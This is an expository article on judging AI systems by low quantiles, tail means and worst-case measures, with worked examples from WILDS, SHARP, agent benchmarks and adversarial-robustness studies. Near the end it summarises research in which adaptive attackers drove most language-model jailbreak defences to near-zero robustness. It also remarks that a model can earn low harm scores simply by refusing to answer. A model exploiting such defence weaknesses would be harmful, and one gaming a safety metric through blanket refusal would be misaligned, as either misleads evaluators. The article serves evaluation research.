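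In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), the variation between attempts is also concentrated in a few tasks. Across 50 repeated tasks, the standard deviation of scores between attempts was 0.007 for the median task and 0.350 for tasks with varying outcomes. Individual attempts passed 19.3% of the time, and sequences of five attempts passed 13.8%. If all tasks had been equally unpredictable, almost no sequence of five would have passed.

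### Averaging before taking the quantile

Many evaluations have two units, such as users and seeds. An evaluator might average each user's scores over the seeds and take a quantile across users, or average each run's scores over the users and take a quantile across seeds. The next table is an invented example with ten users and ten seeds, where each entry is the accuracy of one training run for one user.

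| | Each of seeds 1 to 9 | Seed 10 | Average over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of users 1 to 9 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| User 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average over users | 0.86 | 0.68 | |

With ten scores, the 10% quantile is the lowest score. It is 0.50 across users and 0.68 across seeds. Both are correct, but each is based on averages that hide some of the variation. Averaging over seeds shows that user 10 gets poor results, but it makes seed 10 hard to notice because that seed lowers the other nine users' averages only from 0.90 to 0.88. Averaging over users shows that seed 10 is a bad run, but the other runs each score 0.86, so a reader can't tell that one user in ten gets 0.50.

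Averaging over either seeds or users can hide low accuracies. Suppose user 1 has an accuracy of 0.40 with seed 1, user 2 has 0.40 with seed 2, and so on through user 10, and every other entry in the table is 0.90. Each user's average over seeds and each run's average over users is 0.85. The 10% quantile of either set of averages is therefore 0.85, although every trained model has an accuracy of 0.40 for one of its ten users. Taking the 10% quantile across users within each run, as *WILDS* seems to do, gives 0.40 for every run. The 10% quantile of all 100 entries is also 0.40.

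Something similar happens with real prompts. Maia Polo and colleagues found that, within a single MMLU subject, accuracy under the best and worst templates typically differed by around 10 percentage points for most models. After averaging over all 57 subjects, the differences were relatively small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the best model whichever template they used. The differences shrink because a template that does badly in one subject often does well in another. Even the model whose template rankings were most consistent across subjects scored only 0.45 for consistency, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A low quantile of overall MMLU accuracy across templates would thus be close to the median, and would not show how much a bad template can lower accuracy for a student who only asks about one subject.

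*Say It Another Way* (2025) gives a smaller example from BBQ, a set of questions that test for social bias. Across all paraphrases, Llama-3-8B's performance fell by only 0.12%, but a more formal style raised it by 1.92%, and replacing words with synonyms lowered it by 1.6%. The effect also depended on the subject of the question. Switching between active and passive voice lowered accuracy by 7.34% on questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on questions about sexual orientation.

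An evaluator can calculate any of these quantiles later from a saved table of all the scores, but not from the averages alone.

### The population behind the sample

A quantile describes the population that supplied the scores, and using the system somewhere else can change the whole distribution. *WILDS* demonstrates this with Camelyon17-WILDS, a dataset where a model has to detect tumours in small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals in the Netherlands. The researchers trained the model on images from three hospitals, used the fourth hospital's images to make choices during training, and kept the fifth's for the final test because they looked the most different.

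Across ten seeds, accuracy averaged 84.9% at the fourth hospital, with a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points. At the fifth it averaged 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. If the scores at each hospital were normally distributed, which ten runs are far too few to establish, the 10% quantiles would be about 81% and 62% (the author's own calculation). A team that tested only at the fourth hospital would badly underestimate the risk of a poor run at the fifth.

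The researchers stopped training each model at the point where it did best on images from the fourth hospital, which partly explains why scores there were higher and closer together than at the fifth. This makes the example more realistic, since developers generally make such choices with whatever data they have, and the hospital that later buys the system has no part in them. Models did better on the fifth hospital's images when they trained on some of them. When the researchers moved one of its ten slides into the training data, average accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Results also varied more between runs, with the standard deviation across seeds rising from 6.3 to 9.8 points.

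A low quantile across *hospitals* would require scores from many hospitals. Camelyon17-WILDS has only two that were not in the training data, so it can't provide that quantile, no matter how many models are trained.

The same limit applies to sources of randomness within training. Lehmann and Paromau vary only one source at a time, so each of their quantiles describes only runs that differ in that one source. A team that retrains every few months on new data and searches for settings again varies several sources at once, so its low quantile could be well below that of any single source. McCoy and colleagues started all 100 of their models from the same copy of BERT. They suspect that the results would have varied even more if they had also repeated BERT's original training, which would have taken far more computation.

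For agents, the question is whether the score concerns the benchmark's own tasks or the wider work that those tasks represent. Milletarì and Kundu show the difference for the average success rate. If an evaluator draws M tasks at random and attempts each of them N times, the variance of the measured average is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\text{average of } \rho(1-\rho)}{N}\right)$$

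where τ² is the variance of the true success probabilities between tasks. More attempts shrink only the second term. For a population like the one in their two-task example, with M = 100, the standard deviation of the average is 4.8 percentage points with one attempt per task and 2.7 with 20. It never drops below 2.6, however many attempts there are (the author's own calculation). The formula is for the average, but extra attempts can't fill the gap for a quantile either, because they add no information about tasks outside the sample.

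The formula also assumes that tasks are drawn at random, but benchmark builders often choose them deliberately. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), agent rankings and deployment decisions can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge. In one round of tests in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, for example, the model Sonnet's outcomes varied between attempts on 25.3% of 87 tasks. In a separate round on 50 of the same tasks, with the same configuration, they varied on 46.0%.

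The mix of tasks can change a low quantile a lot even when the agent stays the same. In Milletarì and Kundu's example, the hard task makes up 75% of the work, and the 10% quantile is 0.2. If the hard task made up only 5% of a company's work, the 10% quantile would be 0.8.

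## How bad the results below the quantile are

A quantile doesn't depend on how far below it the worst results fall, so two models with the same quantile can have very different worst results. In an invented example, models D and E each serve 100 users. Both score 0.90 for 80 of them and 0.70 for another 11. For the last nine users, D scores 0.69, while E scores 0.05, getting almost everything wrong. The tenth-lowest score is 0.70 for both models, so both have a 10% quantile of 0.70.

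### The tail mean

The tail mean is the average score in the lowest share u of units. In terms of quantiles, it is the average of q(p) as p runs from 0 to u:

$$M(u) = \frac{1}{u}\int_0^u q(p)\,dp$$

For model E, q(p) is 0.05 for p up to 0.09 and 0.70 from there to 0.10. The 10% tail mean is therefore

$$M(0.10) = \frac{0.09 \times 0.05 + 0.01 \times 0.70}{0.10} = 0.115$$

The same calculation for D gives 0.691. With 100 users, this is the average of the ten lowest scores. If the share isn't a whole number of units, the last unit gets partial weight. For example, 10% of 25 runs is 2.5 runs, so the third-lowest run gets half weight.

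In finance, the average of the worst share u of results is usually called expected shortfall or conditional value at risk (CVaR). Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *Expected Shortfall*, arrive at it by estimating the average of a given percentage of the worst losses in a sample of portfolio returns. It is also the lowest average score that any group making up a share u of the units could have.

Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, use an equivalent formula that separates the quantile from what it leaves out:

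$$M(u) = q(u) - \frac{1}{u}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(q(u) - X,\, 0)\big]$$

The expectation is the average shortfall below the quantile, counting scores at or above it as zero. In model E, nine users in 100 fall short by 0.65, which averages 0.0585 over all users. Dividing by 0.10 gives 0.585, and subtracting that from the quantile, 0.70, gives 0.115 again. For model D, the subtracted term is only 0.009.

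Some publications, including Chan and colleagues', instead define the measure as the average of all scores at or below the quantile. The two definitions agree when exactly a share u of units score at or below the quantile, but ties at the quantile can make them differ. Twenty of E's users score 0.70 or less, and their average is 0.41. That average includes ten users from outside the lowest tenth, so it makes E look much better than 0.115 does.

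A lower quantile would also have shown E's poor results, since the 5% quantile is 0.69 for D and 0.05 for E. But this works only because the badly served group is larger than 5%, and whoever chooses the quantile may not know the group's size.

### When components combine

Quantiles can also mislead when a system has several parts. Suppose a pipeline has one component that finds a document and another that answers a question from it. Each independently scores 0 in 4% of cases and 1 in the rest, so each has a 5% quantile of 1. The pipeline succeeds only when both components do, which happens in 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16% of cases. It fails in the other 7.84%, so its 5% quantile is 0. A team that checked only the 5% quantile of each component would miss this.

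Both components fail at a rate just below the level at which failures start to affect the quantile. *Value at Risk Expected Shortfall and Marginal Risk Contribution* lists this abrupt threshold among the problems of value at risk in finance. At the 1% level, an event with a probability slightly below 1% has no effect on value at risk, but one with a probability of exactly 1% does.

Another problem on the same list is that the value at risk of a whole bank can exceed the sum of the values at risk of its units. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have and called measures with all four "coherent". One of these properties, subadditivity, which value at risk can violate, requires that the risk of two positions held together never exceed the sum of their separate risks.

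For scores, where higher is better, subadditivity means that the low-end figure for a total should be at least the sum of the low-end figures for its parts. In the pipeline, the total is the number of components, out of two, that work in a given case. Each component has a 5% quantile of 1, so subadditivity would require the total to have a 5% quantile of at least 2. It is only 1, because at least one component fails in 7.84% of cases.

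The tail mean passes the test. Each component's lowest 5% of cases consists of the 4% that fail and another 1% that succeed, so its tail mean is 0.2. The lowest 5% of counts consists of 0.16% with no working component and 4.84% with one, so the tail mean is 0.968, well above the 0.4 obtained by adding the components' tail means. Expected shortfall always has this property, which is why Acerbi and Tasche present it as a coherent alternative to value at risk.

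A pipeline's score isn't a sum, so Artzner and colleagues' property doesn't apply to it directly. It still gives a useful limit (the derivation is the author's own). If two scores X and Y lie between 0 and 1, the lower of them is always at least X + Y − 1. It follows that

$$M_{\text{pipeline}}(u) \ge M_X(u) + M_Y(u) - 1$$

whether or not the failures are independent. If each component failed in 2% of cases, each would have a 5% tail mean of 0.6, and the pipeline's could be no lower than 0.2. With independent failures it is 0.208. At 4% the right-hand side is negative, so the components' tail means promise nothing, and the pipeline's tail mean is in fact 0. Quantiles in the same formula would promise 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. When every component simply passes or fails, though, it is easier to add the failure rates, which show at once that the pipeline fails in at most 8% of cases.

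### The case for the quantile

A quantile requires only that the scores can be ranked. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change which unit is at the 10% point, but it can change a tail mean a lot.

This matters for scores without a natural scale, such as ratings of harm. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) collected the answers of 11 language models to 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models rated each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. A formula combined the ratings into a harm score H between 0 and 1, and a second scale, essentially −log(1 − H), stretched out the differences near 1. Higher is worse on both scales, so the tail is the highest 5% of scores.

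The two scales rank any set of answers the same way, but their tail means rank the models differently. On the first scale, qwen3-235b looks slightly safer, with a tail mean of 0.967 against 0.971 for gemini-2.5-pro. On the second, gemini-2.5-pro looks slightly safer, with 3.868 against 3.895. These differences are far too small to establish that either model is better, but the choice of scale still decided their order. Abhishek and colleagues themselves treat the scores as meaningful only for ordering, which is a weak basis for averaging them.

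The ordinary mean relies on the scale just as much, so anyone who reports a mean has already accepted this assumption. It is often reasonable, since an accuracy of 0.05 instead of 0.69 means 64 more wrong answers in every hundred. When only the order of the scores is meaningful, an evaluator can still describe severity by reporting the share of results below each of two or more thresholds, as in the FDA's rules for glucose sensors.

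Quantiles are also less sensitive to extreme values than tail means are. If a logging fault records a reward of −1,000,000 for one of 100 training runs, the 10% quantile moves by at most one place in the sorted list. The tail mean falls by about 100,000 because it averages only ten scores. Checking the individual scores in the tail before relying on their mean can catch such errors.

But the property that protects the quantile from a logging fault also hides E's nine bad scores, and a real disaster can look just like a fault in the data. The quantile can also move more than the tail mean when a single score changes. If E's score for one of the users at 0.70 dropped to 0.05, the 10% quantile would fall from 0.70 to 0.05, while the tail mean would fall only from 0.115 to 0.05. With 100 scores between 0 and 1, changing one of them can't move the 10% tail mean by more than 0.1. Knowing the scores'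 range also makes it possible to put confidence bounds on a tail mean.

Many requirements only limit the share of units that fall below a threshold t, which a quantile can check directly. A tail mean doesn't reveal that share, but a high enough tail mean guarantees that the limit is met. This is because it averages the quantiles up to q(u), so it can't exceed q(u). If the 10% tail mean is at least t, the 10% quantile is too, and the model passes the quantile check.

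The tail-mean check is stricter, sometimes unhelpfully. With t = 0.70, D and E both pass the quantile check but fail the tail-mean check, D by only 0.009. A buyer who could accept a result of 0.69 but not one of 0.05 might require a 10% tail mean of at least 0.65, which D meets but E doesn't.

Another advantage of quantiles is that a simple scoring rule can compare forecasts of them. Suppose two people predict a model's 10% quantile before the results are in. The penalty for each result is 0.9 times its distance from the forecast if it falls below, and 0.1 times the distance if it falls above. Raising the forecast slightly increases the penalty for results below it and reduces the penalty for results above it. With continuous scores, these effects balance when 10% of results lie below the forecast, so the 10% quantile has the lowest expected penalty. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*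 (Gneiting, 2011) showed that no rule of this kind exists for the tail mean alone, although rules exist for forecasts that state the quantile and the tail mean together. Anyone can still calculate a tail mean from a table of scores.

### When the tail mean only repeats the mean

For scores of 0 and 1, the tail mean contains nothing that the failure rate doesn't. Suppose the failure rate p is below u. The lowest share u then contains every failure, and successes fill the remaining u − p, so

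$$M(u) = \frac{u - p}{u} = 1 - \frac{p}{u}$$

At u = 10%, failure rates of 1%, 5% and 9% give tail means of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10. These are more informative than the quantile, which is 1 in all three cases, but they are just the failure rate on a different scale. Two systems in this range will always rank the same way by tail mean and by mean. (The definition that averages everything at or below the quantile does worse here. For a failure rate of 9% it gives 0.91, the overall success rate.)

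Bourigault and colleagues prove a general version that covers graded scores too. Let x* be the highest possible score, and suppose that less than a share u of results fall short of it. Then

$$M(u) = \frac{\text{mean} - (1-u)\,x^*}{u}$$

The lowest share u of the results contains every imperfect result and enough perfect ones to fill that share. Any change in the imperfect results therefore changes the mean and the tail mean together.

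Experiments by Bourigault and colleagues suggest how often this happens in practice. They aimed to estimate a tail mean with as few queries as possible in workflows where a language model answers a question and then reviews its own answer several times. An evaluator can start a review from any chosen answer and level of confidence, without running the earlier steps. The method uses a small pilot sample to estimate how strongly each kind of step affects the tail mean, then uses most of the remaining queries on the steps that matter. They compared it with a version that used each step's effect on the ordinary mean. Both versions also accounted for how often each step occurs.

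On FinQA, a set of numerical questions about financial reports, the two kinds of effect were typically almost identical. The tail-based effect had clearly higher error in 15 of 16 settings and clearly lower error in none. Failures were more frequent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. When the scoring gave confident mistakes almost no credit, the tail-based effect had clearly lower error in 23 of 24 settings. It therefore makes sense to check first what share of results fall short of a perfect score. If that share is below u, the mean is enough to rank the systems, and it is easier to estimate because it doesn't depend on a quantile.

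### Whether rankings change in practice

In their reinforcement learning experiments, Chan and colleagues used the tail mean to measure sudden drops between evaluations and longer declines from the best performance so far within each training run. They ran each of five algorithms 30 times on each of several simulated control tasks. Two of the algorithms, SAC and TD3, had similarly high median performance during training, but SAC was better on every measure of reliability during training, including the tail means.

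SAC and TD3 had the best medians but ranked relatively poorly on the reliability measures taken after training. Chan and colleagues divided these measures by each algorithm's median performance, so the low ranks don't necessarily mean that their worst trials were worse than those of other algorithms. An algorithm with a median of 1,000 and a tail mean of 800 would score 0.8 and rank below one with a median of 100 and a tail mean of 90, which would score 0.9. A buyer who wants to know how bad the worst results are needs the undivided figures.

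On Atari games, the Rainbow algorithm had significantly better median performance than the IQN algorithm, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. Each game had only five training runs, so a tail of 20% or less across runs is just the worst run.

*SHARP* directly compares ranking language models by the mean with ranking them by the tail mean. The next table gives harm on the stretched scale for six of the 11 models. The last column, which the author calculated, is the approximate share of each model's mean that comes from its worst 5% of prompts, or about 45 prompts.

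| Model | Mean harm | Tail mean, worst 5% | Share of the mean from the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 54% |
| claude-3.5-sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 42% |
| gemini-1.5-pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.286 | 22% |
| deepseek-chat | 1.296 | 5.735 | 22% |
| llama3-1-405b | 2.154 | 8.397 | 19% |

The two rankings of the 11 models are the same except that claude-3.5-sonnet and gemini-1.5-pro swap places. The 95% confidence intervals for their tail means overlap considerably (3.30 to 4.25 and 3.15 to 3.83). Abhishek and colleagues also present gpt-oss-120b and deepseek-chat as a "decision flip" between mean and tail risk, but they rank seventh and eighth on both measures.

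The published figures in *SHARP* contain no pair of models to support its abstract's claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. Wherever two models' tail means differ by more than a factor of two, their overall means differ by a factor of at least 2.8. The rankings agree so closely partly because a few terrible answers make up a large part of the mean, especially for the safer models, as the last column of the table shows.

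The tail mean may still be useful for setting a limit. Abhishek and colleagues suggest excluding any model whose tail mean exceeds a chosen tolerance, whatever its average. Such a limit would have the same weaknesses as the scores. A model can get a low harm score by refusing to answer, and two of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested.

A tail mean can only include failures that the scores record. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) give an example in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, which studies software agents that defend simulated computer networks. The simulators usually score the network at the end of each step. If an attacker takes over a machine and the defender restores it within the same step, the usual score doesn't reflect the intrusion. Bates and colleagues instead counted the largest number of machines under the attacker's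 control at any point in the step. They trained agents 25 times per setting, tested them over 1,000 episodes, and used Chan and colleagues' measure with a 5% tail. Agents trained with simple rewards tied to the goal, such as a point for every step with no compromised machine, had less severe worst cases than agents trained with elaborate rewards, as long as they received the simple rewards often enough in training.

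Averages within a single unit can also hide failures. *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?* (Lin, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines federated learning models that adapt to each client, meaning each participating device or organisation. A client's accuracy on its own data mostly reflects the image classes that are common in that data. For three existing methods, this local accuracy rose as the clients' data became less alike, while accuracy on a balanced test of all the classes fell.

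Lin and colleagues measure three accuracies for each client: on its own data, on classes that are rare in that data, and on classes that are absent from it. They keep the lowest of the three and summarise the clients with the lowest results. On a set of satellite and aerial images, their new method beat the best competing method by 2.15% in local accuracy and by 4.61% on this stricter measure.

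## How a low quantile differs from worst-case analysis

Lin and colleagues do a small worst-case analysis when they keep the lowest of each client's three accuracies. Researchers use "worst case" for at least four different quantities, and a low quantile can be above some of them and below others, so it is not simply a milder form of worst-case analysis.

The simplest worst-case measure is the lowest score in a sample, X₍₁₎. Another is the lowest accuracy over named groups, min A_g, where A_g is the average score in group g. A third is W(u), the worst average over all subpopulations, named or not, that contain at least a share u of the units. The last is the lowest score over all allowed inputs, min s(x), where s(x) is the score on input x.

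Model E from the previous section shows how much these measures can differ. It serves 100 users and scores 0.90 for 80 of them, 0.70 for 11 and 0.05 for nine. Suppose 50 of the users live in the north, including all nine with a score of 0.05, and the other 41 have a score of 0.90. The table shows each measure's value for E and what requiring the measure to be at least t would rule out.

| Measure | Value for model E | Ruled out | Still allowed |
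|---|---|---|---|
| 10% quantile, q(0.10) | 0.70 | ten or more of the 100 users below t | nine users with scores as low as 0 |
| Lowest score in a sample, X₍₁₎ | 0.05, if the sample includes one of the nine | a sampled user below t | any score for a user outside the sample |
| Lowest average over named groups, min A_g | 0.747 (the north) | a named group with an average below t | low scores for some members, and for groups that nobody named |
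| Worst average over subpopulations of at least 10%, W(0.10) | 0.115 | any such subpopulation with an average below t | low scores for individuals and smaller subpopulations |
| Lowest score over all allowed inputs, min s(x) | 0, because E gets some inputs wrong | a single allowed input below t, however rare | failures on inputs outside the allowed set |

### The lowest score in a sample

A random sample of ten of E's users would miss all nine badly served users 37% of the time. The lowest score in a sample therefore depends on luck and on the sample's size.

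Suppose someone makes n independent training runs with continuous scores, and then one more. Each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to be the lowest, so the last one falls below all the others with probability 1/(n + 1). That is also the expected share of all possible runs that lie below the minimum of the first n:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(X_{(1)})\big] = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

On average, 10% of all possible runs are worse than the worst of nine observed runs, and 1% are worse than the worst of 99. This share varies from sample to sample, and after n runs it exceeds v with probability (1 − v)ⁿ. After 20 runs, for example, the chance that it exceeds 10% is about 12%.

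Adding runs can lower the minimum score but never raise it. If scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the minimum averages about 0.855 with ten runs, 0.845 with 100 and 0.838 with 1,000 (author's calculation). The 10% quantile of this distribution is 0.857 regardless of the number of runs. If two teams test the same method, the one that does more runs will therefore tend to report a worse minimum, which makes the minimum a poor basis for comparing their results.

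A single example can also decide the minimum. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) discusses robustness measured as a radius, the distance an input can move before the classifier's answer changes. The worst case over a test set is the smallest radius, and removing that one example would probably change the result. The example may also be genuinely borderline, in which case its radius should be small because it lies close to the boundary between two classes.

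### Named groups

*WILDS* ranks models on one of its datasets, FMoW-WILDS, by their accuracy in the worst of five world regions. The models classify satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. The standard model was trained on 76,863 images from before 2013. On 22,108 images from 2016 onwards, its accuracy was 53.0% on average but 32.3% in Africa, the worst region.

| Region | Accuracy on images from the training years | Accuracy on images from 2016 onwards |
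|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |
| All test images | 59.7% | 53.0% |

The result for Africa has little effect on the average because Africa supplied few of the images, probably a little over a tenth of the later ones, judging by the accuracies. Nobody could have predicted the problem from the earlier images, on which the model did better in Africa than in every region except Oceania. When half the training images came from 2013 to 2018, with the total unchanged, accuracy in the worst region rose to 48.6%, so the later African images are not simply harder.

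A low quantile across regions would add nothing here. Each of the five regions is 20% of the list, so the 10% quantile and all others up to 20% equal the minimum, which is Africa's accuracy. Just above 20%, the quantile jumps to Asia's 55.4%. With so few regions, moving from u = 20% to u = 25% would leave Africa out of the result entirely, so it is clearer to publish all five accuracies.

The result also depends on how the groups are chosen. CivilComments-WILDS, a dataset for detecting toxic online comments, checks accuracy separately on toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities, such as Muslim or female. The standard model had an average accuracy of 92.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. The researchers merged some small groups and left out comments that mention mental illness because there were too few for a reliable estimate. They also couldn't reliably estimate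 accuracy on comments that mention two identities. *Classifiers Should Do Well Even on Their Worst Classes* proposes using the classes of any labelled test set as groups, along with broader "superclasses" that combine them.

Small groups also made estimates imprecise in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), which examined predictions for subpopulations of patients. None of the training methods consistently improved worst-case performance over ordinary training on everyone. The study also raises a problem that quantiles across users share. The best achievable score can differ between groups, for example because outcomes in one are harder to predict, so the group with the lowest score isn't necessarily the one the model serves worst relative to what is possible.

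### Subpopulations that nobody named

Models often perform badly for people because of a combination of characteristics that no list of groups includes. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) give the example of a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than the separate results for age and race suggest. They therefore consider every subpopulation above a chosen size.

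The evaluator first chooses attributes Z, such as age and race. Let m(Z) be the average score of people with attributes Z, and let q_m be the quantile function of m(Z). Li and colleagues work with losses. For scores, their result is

$$W(u) = \min_{S}\, \mathbb{E}_S\big[m(Z)\big] = \frac{1}{u}\int_0^u q_m(p)\,dp$$

where the minimum is over all subpopulations S with a share of at least u. The worst average over subpopulations is therefore a tail mean. To see why, sort people by m(Z) and add them to the subpopulation from the bottom up. Stopping before a share u would make it too small, and continuing past u could only bring in people with the same or higher averages.

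The result holds for u between 0 and 1 if the lower tail of m(Z) has a finite average, as it always does when m is accuracy. A subpopulation may include only some of the people who share a set of attributes, as long as they are chosen at random. If no one has an m(Z) of exactly q_m(u), then W(u) is the average of m(Z) over everyone below that quantile.

The tail mean is calculated from m(Z), not from individual scores, so it depends heavily on which attributes Z includes. If Z is only the region, W(0.10) for model E is 0.747, because region alone can't separate the nine badly served users from the rest of the north. If Z identifies each user, W(0.10) is 0.115. Adding more detailed attributes can lower the result but never raise it. In the extreme case, Z includes the input and its correct answer, so a subpopulation can consist entirely of mistakes. W(0.10) is then zero for any classifier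 with an error rate of 10% or more, which is correct but not very useful.

Li and colleagues suggest basing u on the size of a group the evaluator wants to protect. In the warfarin data, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over makes up 5% of the patients, so u = 5% covers every group of at least that size. Alternatively, the evaluator can fix the lowest acceptable average t and find the smallest u for which W(u) is at least t. With t = 0.65 and an individual Z, model D passes for subpopulations of every size because its lowest score is 0.69. Model E passes only for subpopulations of more than about 39% of users, although its 10% quantile is 0.70 (the author's own calculation).

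W(u) depends on the average score for everyone with the same attributes, but the data contain only each person's own score, so sorting the scores is not enough to calculate it. Li and colleagues use part of the data to train a second model that predicts the score from Z, then estimate the tail mean on the rest, correcting for that model's errors. Even with this correction, a poor second model can miss a badly served group.

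### All allowed inputs

Evaluators usually can't test every allowed input, so they look for the lowest score by search or by proof. If a search finds an input that scores 0.2, the worst case is at most 0.2, but it could be lower because the search may have missed a worse input. A proof establishes a score that no allowed input can fall below, so the true worst case lies between that score and the lowest one found by search.

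*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses both methods on defences against prompts designed to make a language model misbehave. The attackers could see inside the model and adapt to each defence. Most of the non-random defences had a measured robustness of nearly 0%. For certain defences that use randomness, the paper proves a lower bound on robustness. According to the paper, a defence with near-0% robustness may still have practical value, since ordinary attackers may not find the prompts that defeat it.

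The best-known work of this kind concerns image classifiers. A pixel change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong answer. Adversarial training counters this by searching for the most damaging allowed change to each training image and training on the altered images. It makes classifiers much less likely to err on altered images but usually lowers their accuracy on unaltered ones.

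### Tolerating failure on a few perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a compromise. Instead of requiring the right answer for every small change (or perturbation) to an image, they draw perturbations at random and tolerate failure on a small share ρ of them. Their main measure is the share of test images that pass:

$$\text{ProbAcc}(\rho) = \text{share of images for which } P(\text{right answer after a random perturbation}) \ge 1-\rho$$

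Here the unit is a perturbation, and each image has its own distribution of scores across perturbations. For graded scores, the measure is the highest score that at most a share ρ of perturbations fall below. This equals q(ρ) unless F is flat at a height of exactly ρ. A quantile is hard to optimise, so the training method instead improves the tail mean, which is never above the quantile.

The test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and changed each pixel value by up to 8/255 of the full range. With ρ = 1%, 88.55% of images passed after training with this method, compared with 82.32% after adversarial training by the common PGD method and 79.17% after ordinary training. Accuracy on unaltered images was 93.82%, about ten points higher than after adversarial training. But when an attacker searched for the most damaging perturbation, accuracy fell to 0.71%. So for at least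 87.8% of the images, the classifier withstood at least about 99% of random perturbations, but the attacker still found one that fooled it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, trained 229 models on seven datasets and concluded that adversarial training usually beats methods designed for probabilistic robustness, even when measured by probabilistic robustness. However, they counted only images that a model classified correctly before any perturbation. Robey and colleagues' code also includes images misclassified before perturbation, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues regard as a possible inconsistency because repeating the same wrong answer isn't robustness.

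Robey and colleagues' published formula, however, counts an image that the model always gets wrong as a failure. Which method looks better therefore depends on the choice of images, as the next table shows for CIFAR-10 with ρ = 1%. The author calculated the figures in italics by assuming that the model correctly classifies the unperturbed version of every image that passes.

| Source and training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Pass rate, all images | Pass rate, correctly classified images | Accuracy under attack |
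|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues: ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | *83.9%* | 1.25% |
| Same source: tail mean | 93.82% | 88.55% | *94.4%* | 0.71% |
| Same source: adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 82.32% | *97.6%* | 47.07% |
| Zhang and colleagues: ordinary | 94.85% | *85.2%* | 89.82% | 0.0% |
| Same source: tail mean | 89.91% | *83.2%* | 92.56% | 0.0% |
| Same source: adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | *82.2%* | 98.01% | 49.18% |

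Adversarial training ranks first in both sets of results when only correctly classified images count, but in neither when all images count, because it misclassifies more of them. People who act on the classifier's answers will usually care about all the images. The advantage of tail-mean training over ordinary training is also less certain than it first appeared, since it disappears in the later results when all images count.

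The two sources used different attacks for the last column, which matters because an attack gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the classifier trained on the tail mean was 41.79% accurate against a 10-step PGD attack and 33.45% accurate against a 20-step one. The C&W attack reduced its accuracy to zero.

More recent work combines the two approaches. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) train models on adversarial examples but give less weight to those with the highest losses, so that the most extreme cases don't dominate. They report consistent gains in probabilistic robustness.

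### The argument for ignoring the rarest cases

Robey and colleagues argue that a few rare perturbations account for most of the accuracy lost in adversarial training. They prove a version of this for a simple problem with two normally distributed classes, a linear classifier and perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. The extra error from requiring robustness shrinks towards zero as d grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√d, for any fixed ρ above zero but not for ρ = 0.

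Only the part of a perturbation that points towards the boundary between the classes does any harm, and in many dimensions a random perturbation points almost entirely in other directions. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. In a ball with that many dimensions, 99% of perturbations move the image less than about 4% as far towards the boundary as the worst one does (the author's own calculation). If perturbations are random, sacrificing accuracy to withstand the worst one protects against something that will almost never happen. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the complaint that adversarial training is overly conservative.

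A similar argument applies to whole environments, such as hospitals. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, point out that no one can train for the worst possible environment without limiting how environments may differ, because the data come from only a few of them. They instead assume that past and future environments come from the same distribution and train for a low quantile of performance across it (in their terms, a high quantile of loss). As u approaches zero, the quantile approaches a score that environments fall below with probability zero. This limit can still be above the true worst case, since it excludes environments that have no chance of occurring.

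Random testing has the same limitation. If one input in a million fails, 1,000 random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A sample of that size can support a claim about the 10% quantile but can't establish that no input fails.

The worst case can also be too pessimistic to help anyone choose between options. If every available defence for a language model scores nearly 0% against the strongest attack, that figure doesn't show which defence would stop the most real attacks.

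### Adversaries, irreversible harm and repeated use

All these arguments assume that inputs come from the distribution that the evaluator sampled, but an attacker chooses inputs to cause failures. The classifier that withstood nearly all random perturbations on most images had an accuracy of 0.71% under attack, because the attacker searched for the rare perturbations that worked. Attackers can also reuse and share an attack that works, so a failure that occurred on one in a million inputs in testing could become common a week later.

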